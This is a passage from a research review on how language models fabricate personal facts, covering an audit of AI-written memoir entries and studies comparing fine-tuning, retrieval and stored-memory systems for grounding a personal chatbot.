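Nearly all of the 12 Verified scenes are facts about her public career or stories she has told for years, such as joining Evernote as employee number eight. In six of the twelve months, the auditor verified no scenes.

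### Inventions that start from something true

Some false claims recurred. Several entries mention Renze's children, but she has none. One describes an RV trip to Disney "with the kids". She once lived in an RV at Disney World, which another entry mentions correctly. Three entries refer to a car accident in adulthood, but her real accident happened when she was a teenager. One of the three describes her in a hospital bed, unsure whether she will walk again. She also lived on a sailboat in Mexico, but the models wrote about her crossing oceans and taking the wheel as the boat took on water.

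These inventions are hard to catch with a quick search, because a search of her records for "car accident" would find one. Renze's own keyword search of the audit notes had this problem. It found five days that touch on the adult accident, but one of the five is the true story from her teens. She treats such counts as upper limits.

The repetition may have occurred because the models wrote several entries in one conversation and a false detail in one entry carried over into later ones. Renze has no record of the order in which they wrote the entries, so nobody can check this.

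A similar mistake appeared in a biography of the *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill, which went on sale in August 2025 without her knowledge. Daring Fireball's *Apple Books and Amazon Are Lousy With AI-Generated Books* (2026) quotes her description of it. The book mixed widely available facts with remarks that could apply to anyone, and it described her elaborate coffee-making ritual at length, although her husband makes the coffee.

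### How far to trust the verdicts

A different language model assigned the verdicts, so the audit's results depend on that model's judgment. Renze ruled on only four points, and in one of them she reversed the model's verdict, which had flagged true statements about her education as false. A language model also drafted the paper, and an earlier version of the paper's disclosure wrongly described the verdicts as human work. Renze corrected this after an outside review.

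She is both the author and the subject, which could bias the results but also meant she could check the verdicts against her own memory. She hardly used this advantage. She could have read a sample of the scenes without seeing the verdicts and said which ones had happened, but she leaves this for future work.

Instead, other language models rated samples of 60 entries from the 2025 book. Renze's figures give the following shares for each rating.

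| Rating | Verified | Weak | Unverified | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original audit (366 days) | 3% | 62% | 30% | 5% |
| Second rater | 3% | 43% | 43% | 10% |
| Third rater | 0% | 82% | 17% | 2% |
| Fourth rater, who saw only short excerpts from the records | 2% | 27% | 72% | 0% |

In all four ratings, very few scenes could be verified. When the verdicts are reduced to Verified or not, the second and third raters matched the original audit on 95% and 98% of days, respectively. These rates are high largely because verified scenes are so rare, and a rater who rejected every scene would also match the audit on about 97% of days. The second rater confirmed only one of the three scenes in its sample that the audit had verified, and the third rater rejected the only such scene in its sample.

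The raters disagreed widely on the middle categories. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.387 for the second rater and 0.573 for the third. Most of the disputes were between Weak and Unverified. In one entry, Renze works 80-hour weeks at Evernote. The job is real, but no record gives those hours. The auditor rated the scene Unverified, and both later raters rated it Weak. The rubric supports either rating because it doesn't define a setting.

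This matters for Renze's main interpretation, "grounded drift," in which the models mostly placed invented scenes in real settings. She writes that Weak was the largest category in three independent ratings, but the second rater assigned 26 days each to Weak and Unverified. She had specified that the interpretation would fail if most failures were Unverified, and in the fourth rating 43 of 59 were. That rater saw only a few passages per entry and could easily have missed a real setting, so its result weakens the interpretation but doesn't refute it.

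The audit also counts a scene as a failure if it happened but was never recorded. Renze may well have cried over a deadline at two in the morning, as one entry says, without ever writing about it. This problem doesn't affect the 5% of scenes that the records contradict, but for the others, the failure rate overstates how much is false. It better measures how often the models wrote without a basis, since even a true scene would usually have been a guess.

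The records are also unusual because few people have published two memoirs. An auditor working from an ordinary person's files would verify even less. The results describe one life, so they don't establish a rate for people in general.

### The same days with and without her records

Models from 2025 are now old, so Renze repeated the task in August 2026 for 60 of the days. She gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 the original prompt, template, sample entries and quotations. In a third version, she also gave GPT-5.4 excerpts from her records and instructed it to use only corroborated material, to say when it did not know, and not to invent employers, events, people or dates.

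A single rater, who did not know which version had produced an entry, judged all 180.

| Model | Records in the prompt | Verified | Weak | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 0 | 1 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 0 | 14 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | Excerpts | 10 | 26 | 24 |

Without her records, neither model produced a scene that the rater could verify. With excerpts, GPT-5.4 produced ten, and its failure rate fell from 100% to 83.3%. If the excerpts and instructions had made no difference, all ten verified scenes would have ended up in the same group by chance about 0.13% of the time (p = 0.0013).

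In the same model, however, scenes with a real setting but unsupported events (the Weak column) rose from 1 to 26. GPT-5.4 wrote generic stories without her records. Once it had real names and places to build on, many of its inventions became more plausible.

Plausible inventions are harder to remove. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, had a model rewrite synthetic résumés to suit job advertisements, then corrected 60 of the rewritten résumés by hand using a list of true claims. The model had invented names or other identity details in six places, and Takano caught all of them. Of 244 other new claims that the original résumés didn't support, 111 remained after the review. These results come from one reviewer, but a person checking 26 believable scenes about Renze would face much the same problem.

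Part of the rise from 1 to 26 may come from how the rater worked. Software searched the records for words from each entry and gave the rater whatever it found. An entry written from the records would share more of their wording, so the search would more often find the passage that shows the setting is real.

### Was it a fair test of retrieval?

Renze's retrieval was much cruder than a search by meaning. For each day, software took the first six words of at least four letters from the quotation, skipping very common ones. It then counted how many of those words appeared in each line of her records and passed the six best three-line windows to the model.

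A story can illustrate a quotation's theme without using any of the quotation's words. For "A journey of a thousand miles begins with a single step", the software would search for "journey", "thousand", "miles", "begins", "single" and "step". A line about a thousand new users in a single day would score well, while a story about starting a company at a kitchen table could score zero. The model would then have to write a memory from the passage about user numbers. Ten verified scenes are therefore a low estimate of what a better search could achieve.

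The scoring also counts against retrieval. The rater had to mark an entry Unverified if it contained nothing checkable, so an entry counted as a failure even if it followed the instructions by stating that there was no suitable memory. Deng's test, by contrast, gave credit for declining. Some of the 24 Unverified entries may contain only a reflection, with nothing invented. If the other verdicts are correct, between 43% and 83% of entries contain an unsupported scene.

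The rater saw passages found by searching with the entry's own words, and these might not include the passages GPT-5.4 had used. An entry that accurately described a scene from her memoir could therefore look unsupported.

However, the design may give retrieval too much credit, because Renze introduced the excerpts together with strict instructions and did not test the instructions alone. The ten verified scenes probably do depend on her records, since GPT-5.4 could hardly have produced them from the instructions alone. The drop in Unverified scenes from 59 to 24 is harder to attribute to either change.

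### A task that demands a story

The template called for an anecdote every day, even when her records contained no suitable one. A request for a memory to fit a quotation presupposes a whole event, rather than a single fact as in the question about Ines's brother, and a model can satisfy it with almost any invention. Renze did not test a template that let the model omit the anecdote, so her audit can't show how much of the invention came from requiring one.

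Takano's experiment gives better evidence, because the model had the full résumé in its prompt, so a failed search could not have caused the errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote ten synthetic résumés for two job advertisements each, three times. Of the 60 results, 58 contained at least one unsupported claim or altered fact, and the average was 6.8 per résumé. When the prompt included strict rules against adding facts, 30 of 60 still contained at least one, but the average fell to 0.92.

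Each advertisement also asked for one qualification the candidate lacked, such as a certificate or experience with a tool. In a set of résumés written without the strict rules, the model falsely implied that the candidate had it 47% of the time. Takano also listed other plausible qualifications that each candidate lacked and the advertisement did not mention. Together, these produced 0.35 false claims per résumé, fewer than the single requested qualification did. The strict rules cut the rate for the requested qualification from 47% to 5%.

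In a smaller run without the rules, the newer Claude Fable 5 was less influenced by the advertisement, claiming the missing requirement in only about one case in ten, but 18 of its 20 résumés still contained something unsupported.

The wording of a request may also affect how often models invent things. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that no program could satisfy, many of them for software packages that do not exist. The models wrote baseless code for 64% of requests phrased as routine documentation work, and for 43% to 44% of those phrased as a question from a learner or a casual asker. The gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 8 to 34 points, partly because each request appeared in only one phrasing. Renze's prompt, which ended "please generate the entry for this quote, using the template above", resembles the routine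 requests.

A creative task does not have to produce false claims, however. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 79 models the same 80 creative prompts, which set out the facts or limits the answer had to respect. They scored each response once for new ideas that the prompt allowed and once for content it did not support. On all 55 prompts where the scores varied enough to compare, models that scored higher for new ideas tended to produce less unsupported content (the median rank correlation was −0.63).

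Some of that relationship comes from the scoring, because an idea earned full credit only if it passed a check for support. Models that are stronger overall may also do better on both measures. After Tang and colleagues adjusted for these overlaps, only 23 of 189 comparisons between particular kinds of imagination and unsupported content still showed a relationship, but in 22 of them more imagination went with less unsupported content. Their prompts also told the model which facts were fixed, whereas Renze's original template asked for a personal story and left the events of her life up to the model.

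Some researchers openly use models to fill gaps. *Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2025) asks models to supply a missing event in a historical person's timeline, to help reconstruct lives that archives neglected. Readers know that part of such a reconstruction is conjecture, whereas Renze's entries present every scene as her own memory.

She proposes that when no record supports a story, the entry should keep its lesson and drop the scene. Entries for the other days would use a growing collection of verified anecdotes. She has not yet measured how well this works. A developer could give Ines's chatbot the same choice. If somebody asks for a story about Ines's childhood to use in a birthday speech, the chatbot could offer an event from her messages or reply that she never wrote about her childhood.

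## Fine-tuning, retrieval and both, compared on the same facts

A developer can put Ines Falk's move to Leeds into an adapter, supply it in the prompt through retrieval, or do both. Deng tested an adapter and retrieval separately, but several other studies also combine them. Most of these studies count only correct answers, so a model can score higher without inventing fewer facts.

### Conversations with and without Wikipedia

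In an early study, *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BART-Large, a 400-million-parameter model, on conversations in which one speaker could consult Wikipedia. One version had to reply from its weights alone. The others also received passages retrieved from Wikipedia, both during training and in the test. Researchers from the same laboratory then rated 100 replies on topics absent from the training conversations. They counted a reply as a hallucination if any part of it was false or mixed up different ideas.

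| Version | Passages | Contains a hallucination | Contains correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0 | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

In a conversation about the French footballer Thierry Henry, the version without retrieval replied that he was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. Two versions with retrieval gave his correct birth year, 1977.

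RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for retrieval grounding. The two RAG versions differ in when they combine the passages. If x is the conversation, z a passage and yᵢ the i-th token of the reply, then

RAG-Sequence: p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × Π_i p(yᵢ | x, z, earlier tokens)

RAG-Token: p(y | x) = Π_i Σ_z p(z | x) × p(yᵢ | x, z, earlier tokens)

Suppose one passage says Ines moved to Leeds in April, another says a colleague moved to Cardiff in June, and the search weights them equally. Given either passage, the model gives that passage's town and month a probability of 1. RAG-Sequence then gives "Leeds in April" and "Cardiff in June" a probability of 50% each. RAG-Token averages the two predictions again at every token, so "Leeds in June" gets ½ × ½, or 25%, although neither passage supports it. This fits RAG-Token's higher hallucination rate but can't fully explain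 it, because Fusion-in-Decoder also reads all the passages together and had the lowest rate with five passages.

Both methods produced more hallucinations with 25 passages than with five. The raters saw a retrieved passage beside each reply from the retrieval versions, so they could tell which replies used retrieval. This could have influenced their ratings, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 68% to between 8% and 22%.

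### Recent events and little-known people

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) tried to teach their models the facts needed for the test, which Shuster and colleagues had not done. The test had 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023. The researchers took three 7-billion-parameter models whose original training had ended before these events and trained each one further on Wikipedia text about them, with or without ten paraphrases of each passage. They also let the models retrieve from the same text.

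| System | Mistral | Llama 2 | Orca 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1% | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Trained on the text | 50.4% | 21.9% | 51.1% |
| Trained on the text and paraphrases | 58.8% | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Retrieval | 87.5% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| Retrieval, after training with paraphrases | 83.0% | 52.0% | 82.6% |

Training on the plain text left Llama 2 below the 25% accuracy expected from random guessing. Paraphrases helped all three models, and accuracy kept rising as the researchers added more. Retrieval still did far better, and training a model before giving it the passages lowered its accuracy each time.

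Ovadia and colleagues also used questions from five established exam subjects, such as anatomy and astronomy, where the original models already knew some of the answers. Retrieval beat training in 28 of 30 comparisons. Adding training to retrieval raised accuracy in eight comparisons, lowered it in 17 and made no difference in five. The design helped retrieval somewhat, because GPT-4 wrote the questions about recent events from the same passages that the software could retrieve, and because the retrieval scores for the exam subjects are the best from five settings for the number of passages.

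This study measured only correct answers. Software took whichever listed option had the highest probability under the model, so every question got an answer even when the model lacked the relevant fact. The results can't show whether the model would have invented an answer if "I don't know" had been allowed.

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, let the models write their own answers. They tested twelve models of 80 million to 11 billion parameters on questions mostly about little-known people and things, such as which city a certain Lisa Miller was born in. They used a language model to write training questions and answers from the opening summaries of the relevant Wikipedia pages, then trained adapters on these with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the base model's weights at lower precision.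 In the main retrieval test, the model always received the summary of the right page. The table gives the share of correct answers on PopQA, one of three question sets.

| Model | Neither | Adapter | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-small (80 million) | 2.7% | 7.3% | 47.5% | 61.4% |
| StableLM2 (1.6 billion) | 17.0% | 21.8% | 76.1% | 82.1% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 21.5% | 30.7% | 80.3% | 78.4% |
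| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 32.5% | 32.8% | 81.3% | 81.5% |

Most of the smaller models did best with both fine-tuning and retrieval, while the larger ones gained or lost little from the adapter. Soudani and colleagues conclude that training on facts weakens the reasoning of larger models. Their results are less clear with a real search. The best search tool ranked the right summary first for only 59% of PopQA questions, and Mistral's accuracy with retrieval fell to 60.1%. Adding the adapter raised it to 61.2%, but on another question set it lowered Mistral's accuracy from 81.5% to 79.2%.

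The training method had a much larger effect on how well a model used retrieved text. The researchers also updated all the weights of StableLM2 on a large set of automatically generated questions and answers. Before this training, the model answered 76.1% of the PopQA questions correctly when the prompt included the right passage. Afterwards it answered only 5.9% correctly with the passage and 14.2% without it. When the researchers trained an adapter on the same questions instead, the model still answered 74.8% correctly with the passage. Training on questions without passages can apparently teach a model to ignore passages in its prompt, and using an adapter largely avoided this.

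Soudani and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it. They acknowledge that a reply listing several names passes if one of them is right, so an answer scored as correct can still include invented names. StableLM2's score of 82.1% means that at most 17.9% of its replies lacked the right name, but it doesn't show how many of those were false and how many were refusals.

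### More recent comparisons

*How To Train Your World Model* (2026) cites these two studies for "widespread agreement" that retrieval is more effective for acquiring knowledge, especially if it is specialised or less popular. It adds that neither method is strictly superior. Two other studies from 2026 report training methods that beat retrieval, though for different reasons.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, wrote more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events in 2024 that each required combining several facts. They trained rank-16 adapters on three older 7-billion-parameter models. Without new information, Mistral answered 27.6% of the questions correctly. Training on the articles raised this to 32.0%, retrieval to 65.4%, and training on questions and answers to 81.3%. The four conditions ranked in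 the same order for the other two models.

The 81.3% does not show that the adapter had learned the events better than retrieval could supply them. One language model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, both from the same short pieces of text, so the training could teach both the tested facts and the question format. Similar training raised Mistral's accuracy on an older set of science questions from about 35% to 80%, although those training questions were not written to cover the facts in the test. The trained version also chose its answer through an added classifier, while the retrieval version had to produce an option's letter as its next token. Yang and colleagues did not combine training with retrieval, and they counted only correct answers.

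The second exception is Fang and colleagues' self-distilled adapter, which beat retrieval on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also compared three model sizes on questions about synthetic users.

| System | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distilled adapter | 57.4% | 59.9% | 62.6% |
| All extracted notes in the prompt | 48.0% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Retrieval | 45.6% | 47.8% | 47.4% |

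The larger models used the full notes much better, and at 27 billion parameters the adapter led by only 1.2 points. Retrieval hardly improved with model size, which suggests that the search often missed the relevant information. This comparison is more useful for Ines's chatbot than those based on news or Wikipedia because it concerns personal records and includes questions about details the user never gave. The researchers also distinguished invented answers from omissions. Among the adapter ranks they tested, rank 128 produced the most inventions, while accuracy was almost the same from rank 16 to rank 64.

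An adapter's lead over retrieval can therefore reflect a poor search. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) allows a comparison without search. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. The original model answered 4% of questions about such facts correctly, and 91% when the prompt contained the fact. After training on varied examples of each fact, the model answered 46% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. The questions tested direct recall and whether the model could apply a fact or combine it with other knowledge. These figures, too, count correct answers.

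### An adapter and the text together

Ovadia and colleagues trained their models on plain text, which Back and colleagues later found to be the weakest format for an adapter. Back and colleagues also tested whether adapters help when the model has the source text in its prompt. They used two sets of questions about long texts: NarrativeQA, which is scored by word overlap with a reference answer, and QuALITY, which is multiple-choice. Some adapters covered a whole text. Others each covered one section, and software picked the one that best matched the question or merged the best three.

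| System | NarrativeQA, Llama-3.1-8B | NarrativeQA, Qwen3-8B | QuALITY, Llama-3.1-8B | QuALITY, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text adapter only | 27.1 | 25.8 | 42.4% | 44.1% |
| Retrieval | 29.2 | 31.2 | 63.8% | 64.5% |
| Retrieval and three merged adapters | 35.6 | 37.6 | 60.3% | 64.3% |
| Full text | 33.8 | 35.2 | 70.2% | 72.9% |
| Full text and whole-text adapter | 35.4 | 32.3 | 64.1% | 67.5% |
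| Full text and best-matching section adapter | 33.6 | 24.5 | 58.7% | 64.3% |
| Full text and three merged adapters | 38.8 | 37.2 | 69.2% | 76.3% |

The researchers also tested two smaller models, which makes eight comparisons for each combination. Adding three merged adapters to the full text raised the score in seven of the eight, while adding only the best-matching section adapter lowered it in seven. Software can easily choose the wrong section, and an adapter trained on the wrong section seems to interfere with the model's answers even when the right text is in the prompt. Merging three adapters may weaken the effect of each wrong one.

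Back and colleagues conclude that combining an adapter with outside text works better than using either alone. Their results support this more clearly for NarrativeQA than for QuALITY. On NarrativeQA, a whole-text adapter with retrieval beat retrieval alone for all four models, though the gain for Qwen3-8B was only 0.2. NarrativeQA is scored by word overlap, so an adapter could also raise the score just by learning to phrase its answers like the reference answers. Phrasing can't help on QuALITY, which is multiple choice, and there the whole-text adapter made both of the larger models worse when they had the full text.

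For all four models, the published QuALITY scores for a whole-text adapter are identical to two decimal places with and without retrieval. This is probably an error, because the scores would be unlikely to match so closely if the models had received the retrieved passages. These results therefore shouldn't count as evidence that an adapter cancels out the benefit of retrieval.

Neither test measures how often the model invents facts. Combining an adapter with retrieval may give Ines's chatbot better answers about Leeds, but the adapter may also make it more likely to name a brother when the retrieved passages mention none. Testing this would require asking the chatbot absence questions with the adapter alone, with retrieval alone and with both.

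### Characters with a written record

Sergeant Blackwell is a virtual soldier who answered visitors' questions in a New York museum, and Ada and Grace are virtual twins who guided visitors at the Museum of Science in Boston. Their designers wrote all their replies in advance, so each has a fixed record against which researchers can check new replies. Pal and Traum (2025), in *Beyond Simple Personas*, used GPT-4o, without any fine-tuning, to play these characters in three ways:

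- The *summary* version had a prose description of the character in every prompt.
- The *knowledge graph* version had a list of facts in the form of subject, relation and object, such as "Blackwell, occupation, soldier".
- The *retrieval* version had only the three most similar earlier questions, with their answers.

A language model had produced both the summary and the graph from the full set of questions and answers. The researchers also tested the original museum software, which chooses one of the written replies.

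This study measured inventions, though with an automatic judge. A model called Lynx received everything the character was known to have said and scored from 0 to 1 how well the new reply agreed with it. Google's Gemini rated how well the reply addressed the question and how much it sounded like the character, each on a scale up to 5.

| Character | Version | Supported by the record | Relevance | In character | Average length in letters and spaces |
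|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | Knowledge graph | 0.732 | 4.53 | 3.65 | 204 |
| Blackwell | Summary | 0.536 | 4.46 | 3.85 | 252 |
| Blackwell | Retrieval | 0.363 | 4.35 | 3.94 | 342 |
| Twins | Knowledge graph | 0.869 | 4.67 | 3.85 | 220 |
| Twins | Summary | 0.813 | 4.53 | 3.98 | 430 |
| Twins | Retrieval | 0.772 | 4.41 | 4.00 | 489 |

Retrieval had the lowest support scores, but differences in prompt and reply length may partly explain this. The graph and summary prompts contained more than 2,000 tokens about Blackwell, while the retrieval prompt contained 110. The retrieval version also wrote the longest replies, which gave it more opportunities to add unsupported claims. Pal and Traum did not compare replies of equal length or put the complete original answers in the prompt.

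When a visitor asked whether Blackwell liked Thanksgiving, the graph version referred the visitor to "the PAO", presumably the public affairs officer. Blackwell's designers had written this as one of his stock ways to avoid a question. The retrieval version said the food was pretty good. The summary version said he thinks about his service and the people he has lost. This last reply resembles the invented scenes in Renze's book, which also start from a real part of someone's life.

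The graph also had a drawback. In the written record, Grace jokes that her program finished twenty minutes before Ada's. The retrieval version used this joke to answer which twin is older, but the graph version replied that it didn't have the information. Reducing a record to short facts can leave out jokes and asides, which probably make up a good deal of what Ines wrote to her friends. The museum software scored highest for staying in character, at 4.18 for Blackwell, but lowest for relevance, at 3.46, because it could only repeat written replies.

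*RoleRAG* (Wang, Leung and Shen, 2025) also uses a graph to guide retrieval for characters. The paper attributes false replies to two causes: confusion between similar names, and a model's failure to recognise what its character would not know. The first could make Ines's chatbot mistake a colleague's brother for hers, and the second could make it invent a brother.

### An adapter and a diary for each simulated person

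The LifeMem system gives each simulated person both an adapter and a searchable record. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, built it to predict how people answer surveys. They used three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters to simulate each of 100 people who had answered all fifteen rounds of a long-running British household survey.

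The outside memory is a list of dated life events, which the researchers made from survey answers and rewrote as statements addressed to the person. For each new question, the software ranks the events by

score = similarity to the question × exp(−0.105 × waves since the event)

An event from six waves ago keeps 53% of its similarity score. The five highest-scoring events go into the prompt, and the software never deletes older events. After each wave, the same events are also used to train a rank-8 adapter, along with a few randomly chosen earlier examples to reduce forgetting.

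The main measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the simulated people's answers and the real people's answers, where lower is better.

| Model | Adapter and events | Events only | Adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.45 | 5.09 | 4.76 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 1.97 | 3.85 | 2.44 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.69 | 3.42 | 3.28 |

The combination did best on all three models, which is evidence that an adapter and a record can work better together than either does alone. However, the study did not measure how often the models got facts right or invented events. It compared properties of the population: the overall distribution of answers, the variety of answers within social groups, and the pattern of changes between waves. The overall distribution would stay the same if the simulations of a policy's supporter and an opponent swapped answers, although both would be wrong. The simulated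 people answered survey questions rather than telling stories about their lives, so they had little chance to invent events.

LifeMem's adapter is probably better suited to attitudes than to facts. A developer could likewise try an adapter for Ines's tone and opinions and a dated record for events. The dates would also help with questions about where she lived before the move, which Siavoshian and colleagues' adapters could not answer reliably.

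### Training a model to use retrieved passages

A developer can also fine-tune a model to read passages without teaching it the facts in them. To teach the fact, a training example contains the question "Where did Ines move in the spring of 2023?" and the answer "Leeds". To teach reading, the example also contains five passages, one of which mentions her new flat in Leeds. The two examples train different probabilities:

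training on the fact: p(Leeds | question)

training to use passages: p(Leeds | question, passages)

In the first case, the model can get the answer right only by storing the town in its weights. In the second, it can copy the town from the prompt, even if it has never seen that town before. If Ines moves again, the developer only has to update the record. The examples can come from other people's records, so that the weights contain nothing about her.

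If the imitation argument is right, such examples should also be less likely to teach the model to guess, because the prompt contains the fact. The developer can add examples in which none of the passages answers the question and the right reply is that Ines never mentioned it. One of those passages could be about a colleague's brother, so that the model learns to leave him out.

Soudani and colleagues describe RAFT, a 2024 method, as training a model to ignore documents that don't help answer the question. Shuster and colleagues had already trained their models with retrieved passages in 2021. They did not report ratings for a model that received passages only during testing, so the fall in hallucinations combines the effect of the passages with the effect of learning to use them.

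A newer method, RAG-HAT, directly trains a model not to invent facts. According to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a detection model first finds unsupported statements in answers based on retrieved text and explains what is wrong with them. GPT-4 then uses these explanations to correct the answers, and DPO training uses the pairs of original and corrected answers. The survey reports that this lowered hallucination rates but gives no figures.

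Adapters can learn other skills that involve retrieved text. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) trained LoRA adapters to ask for clarification when a question has several plausible readings. The small model Granite-4.0-micro scored 56.8% (F1) with only a prompt and 89.7% with an adapter. The much larger GPT-5.6 Sol, also with only a prompt, missed more of the plausible readings. The study scored the clarifying questions and did not measure whether the final answers contained fewer inventions. If a friend asks Ines's chatbot about "the move" and the retrieved messages describe two, the chatbot could use this skill to ask which one the friend means, instead of combining the town from one with the date of the other.

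## Why models still invent when text has been retrieved

Ines Falk's chatbot can ask which of two moves a friend means only if her records contain both and the search finds both. Retrieval puts several steps between her messages and the answer, and any of them can introduce an error. Software may have stored a fact wrongly. The search may return passages that lack the answer, or the model may ignore a good passage and answer from its weights. It may also copy the right fact and then add details of its own. In Renze's test, 83.3% of the entries that GPT-5.4 wrote with excerpts from her records still failed verification, and her figures don't show how many failures came from each step.

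### Errors in the stored notes

Deng's software searched the users' original text. Many memory systems for chatbots instead extract short notes about the user from each conversation, then search and update those notes. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured how often errors enter during this process. They ran six such systems on long conversations between 20 synthetic users and an assistant. Fang and colleagues later took their test users from the same collection. For each system, GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, answered 3,467 questions using the notes the system retrieved.

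The researchers also planted false suggestions, in which the assistant mentions something untrue about the user and the user doesn't confirm it. In one example, the assistant says that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user thanks it and talks about Linda and Joseph, but the system stores Mark.

| System | Facts extracted | False suggestions saved | Updates missed | Wrong answers | No answer given |
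|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 55% | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 43% | 74% | 19% | 28% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43% | 44% | 75% | 19% | 26% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 48% | 82% | 22% | 24% |
| Memobase | 15% | 19% | 94% | 30% | 35% |
| Zep | Not measured | Not measured | 52% | 22% | 23% |

MemOS extracted the most facts but also saved the most false suggestions. Memobase saved the fewest false suggestions but missed most of the real facts. Saving false suggestions is a particular risk with a chatbot that already invents facts. If the chatbot tells Ines that her brother Daniel must be pleased, and she ignores the remark, the software may save this invented brother as a fact, which retrieval could then supply as written support for the invention.

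The systems made wrong updates in at most about 1% of cases, but they missed 37% to 94% of the updates they should have made. Chen, Niu and colleagues attribute this mostly to the extraction step, since a system can't update a fact it never stored. If the system did store the old fact, a missed update leaves it in place. One user announced a promotion to senior researcher, and the system later gave her job title as lead research scientist.

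Missing notes lead to fewer wrong answers than false notes do, at least in some systems. When the researchers padded each user's conversations to about a million tokens with unrelated material, Mem0 extracted only 3% of the facts. The share of questions it left unanswered doubled to 55%, but its share of wrong answers fell slightly, from 19% to 17%. Memobase gave the most wrong answers and had the least accurate notes. Its notes scored 32% before the padding, against about 60% for Mem0, MemOS and Supermemory. GPT-4o did the scoring and may have marked some refusals as wrong answers, an error Fang and colleagues found in the judge they used on the same collection.

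Chen, Niu and colleagues did not test a fix. Keeping the original messages with their dates is a sensible precaution, so that information in a later message can replace what came earlier. Dated records worked well in Siavoshian and colleagues' test.

A wrong record is also easier to correct than a wrong adapter, once somebody has found the error. *KARLA* (2026), which has a model retrieve facts from a knowledge base, swapped all the facts about each test subject for those of another subject of the same type. LoRA adapters needed hundreds of further training steps to learn the new facts, whereas an edited record can be used for the next question.

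### Passages that lack the answer

Sometimes none of the retrieved passages answers the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a precise test for this. A text is sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the text. That answer doesn't have to be true, so software can apply the test without knowing the right answer.

Sufficiency is a stricter standard than relevance. The text "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. A message about a colleague's brother may be relevant to a question about Ines's brother, but it can't be sufficient to answer it.

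Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult questions by hand, 63 with sufficient text and 52 without. They then tested five models from 2024, without fine-tuning them.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Abstained, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
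| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most reliable model when the retrieved text contained the answer, but among the worst when it did not. Gemma, a smaller open model, also gave many wrong answers when the text was sufficient, so better retrieval would fix a smaller share of its errors. There were so few questions that each one changes a figure by about two points.

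Joren and colleagues also report that models abstain less once they have retrieved text. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.1% to 52%. Part of this drop is desirable, because retrieval makes many questions answerable. The 100% figure matches Gemini's result on FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, where 77% of the questions came with enough text to answer them.

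The results for Mistral 7B are closer to Ines's case because the researchers also trained rank-4 adapters on 2,000 questions with passages. In two of the three training sets, they replaced 400 answers with "I don't know". Each question in the Musique set combines two to four facts.

| Version of Mistral 7B | Musique, wrong | Musique, abstained | HotpotQA, wrong | HotpotQA, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
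| No passages | 63.6% | 29.8% | 60.4% | 7.6% |
| Passages | 59.4% | 11.8% | 44.2% | 9.2% |
| Passages, adapter trained on true answers | 68.6% | 0% | 56.6% | 0% |
| Same, 400 random answers replaced | 75.8% | 1.2% | 57.6% | 0.8% |
| Same, 400 answers with insufficient text replaced | 74.8% | 2.2% | 56.8% | 2.0% |

On Musique, retrieved passages raised correct answers by 22 points but lowered wrong answers by only four, because abstentions fell by 18. Every adapter then made wrong answers more common than with passages alone. Even replacing the answers to questions whose text was insufficient restored hardly any abstentions.

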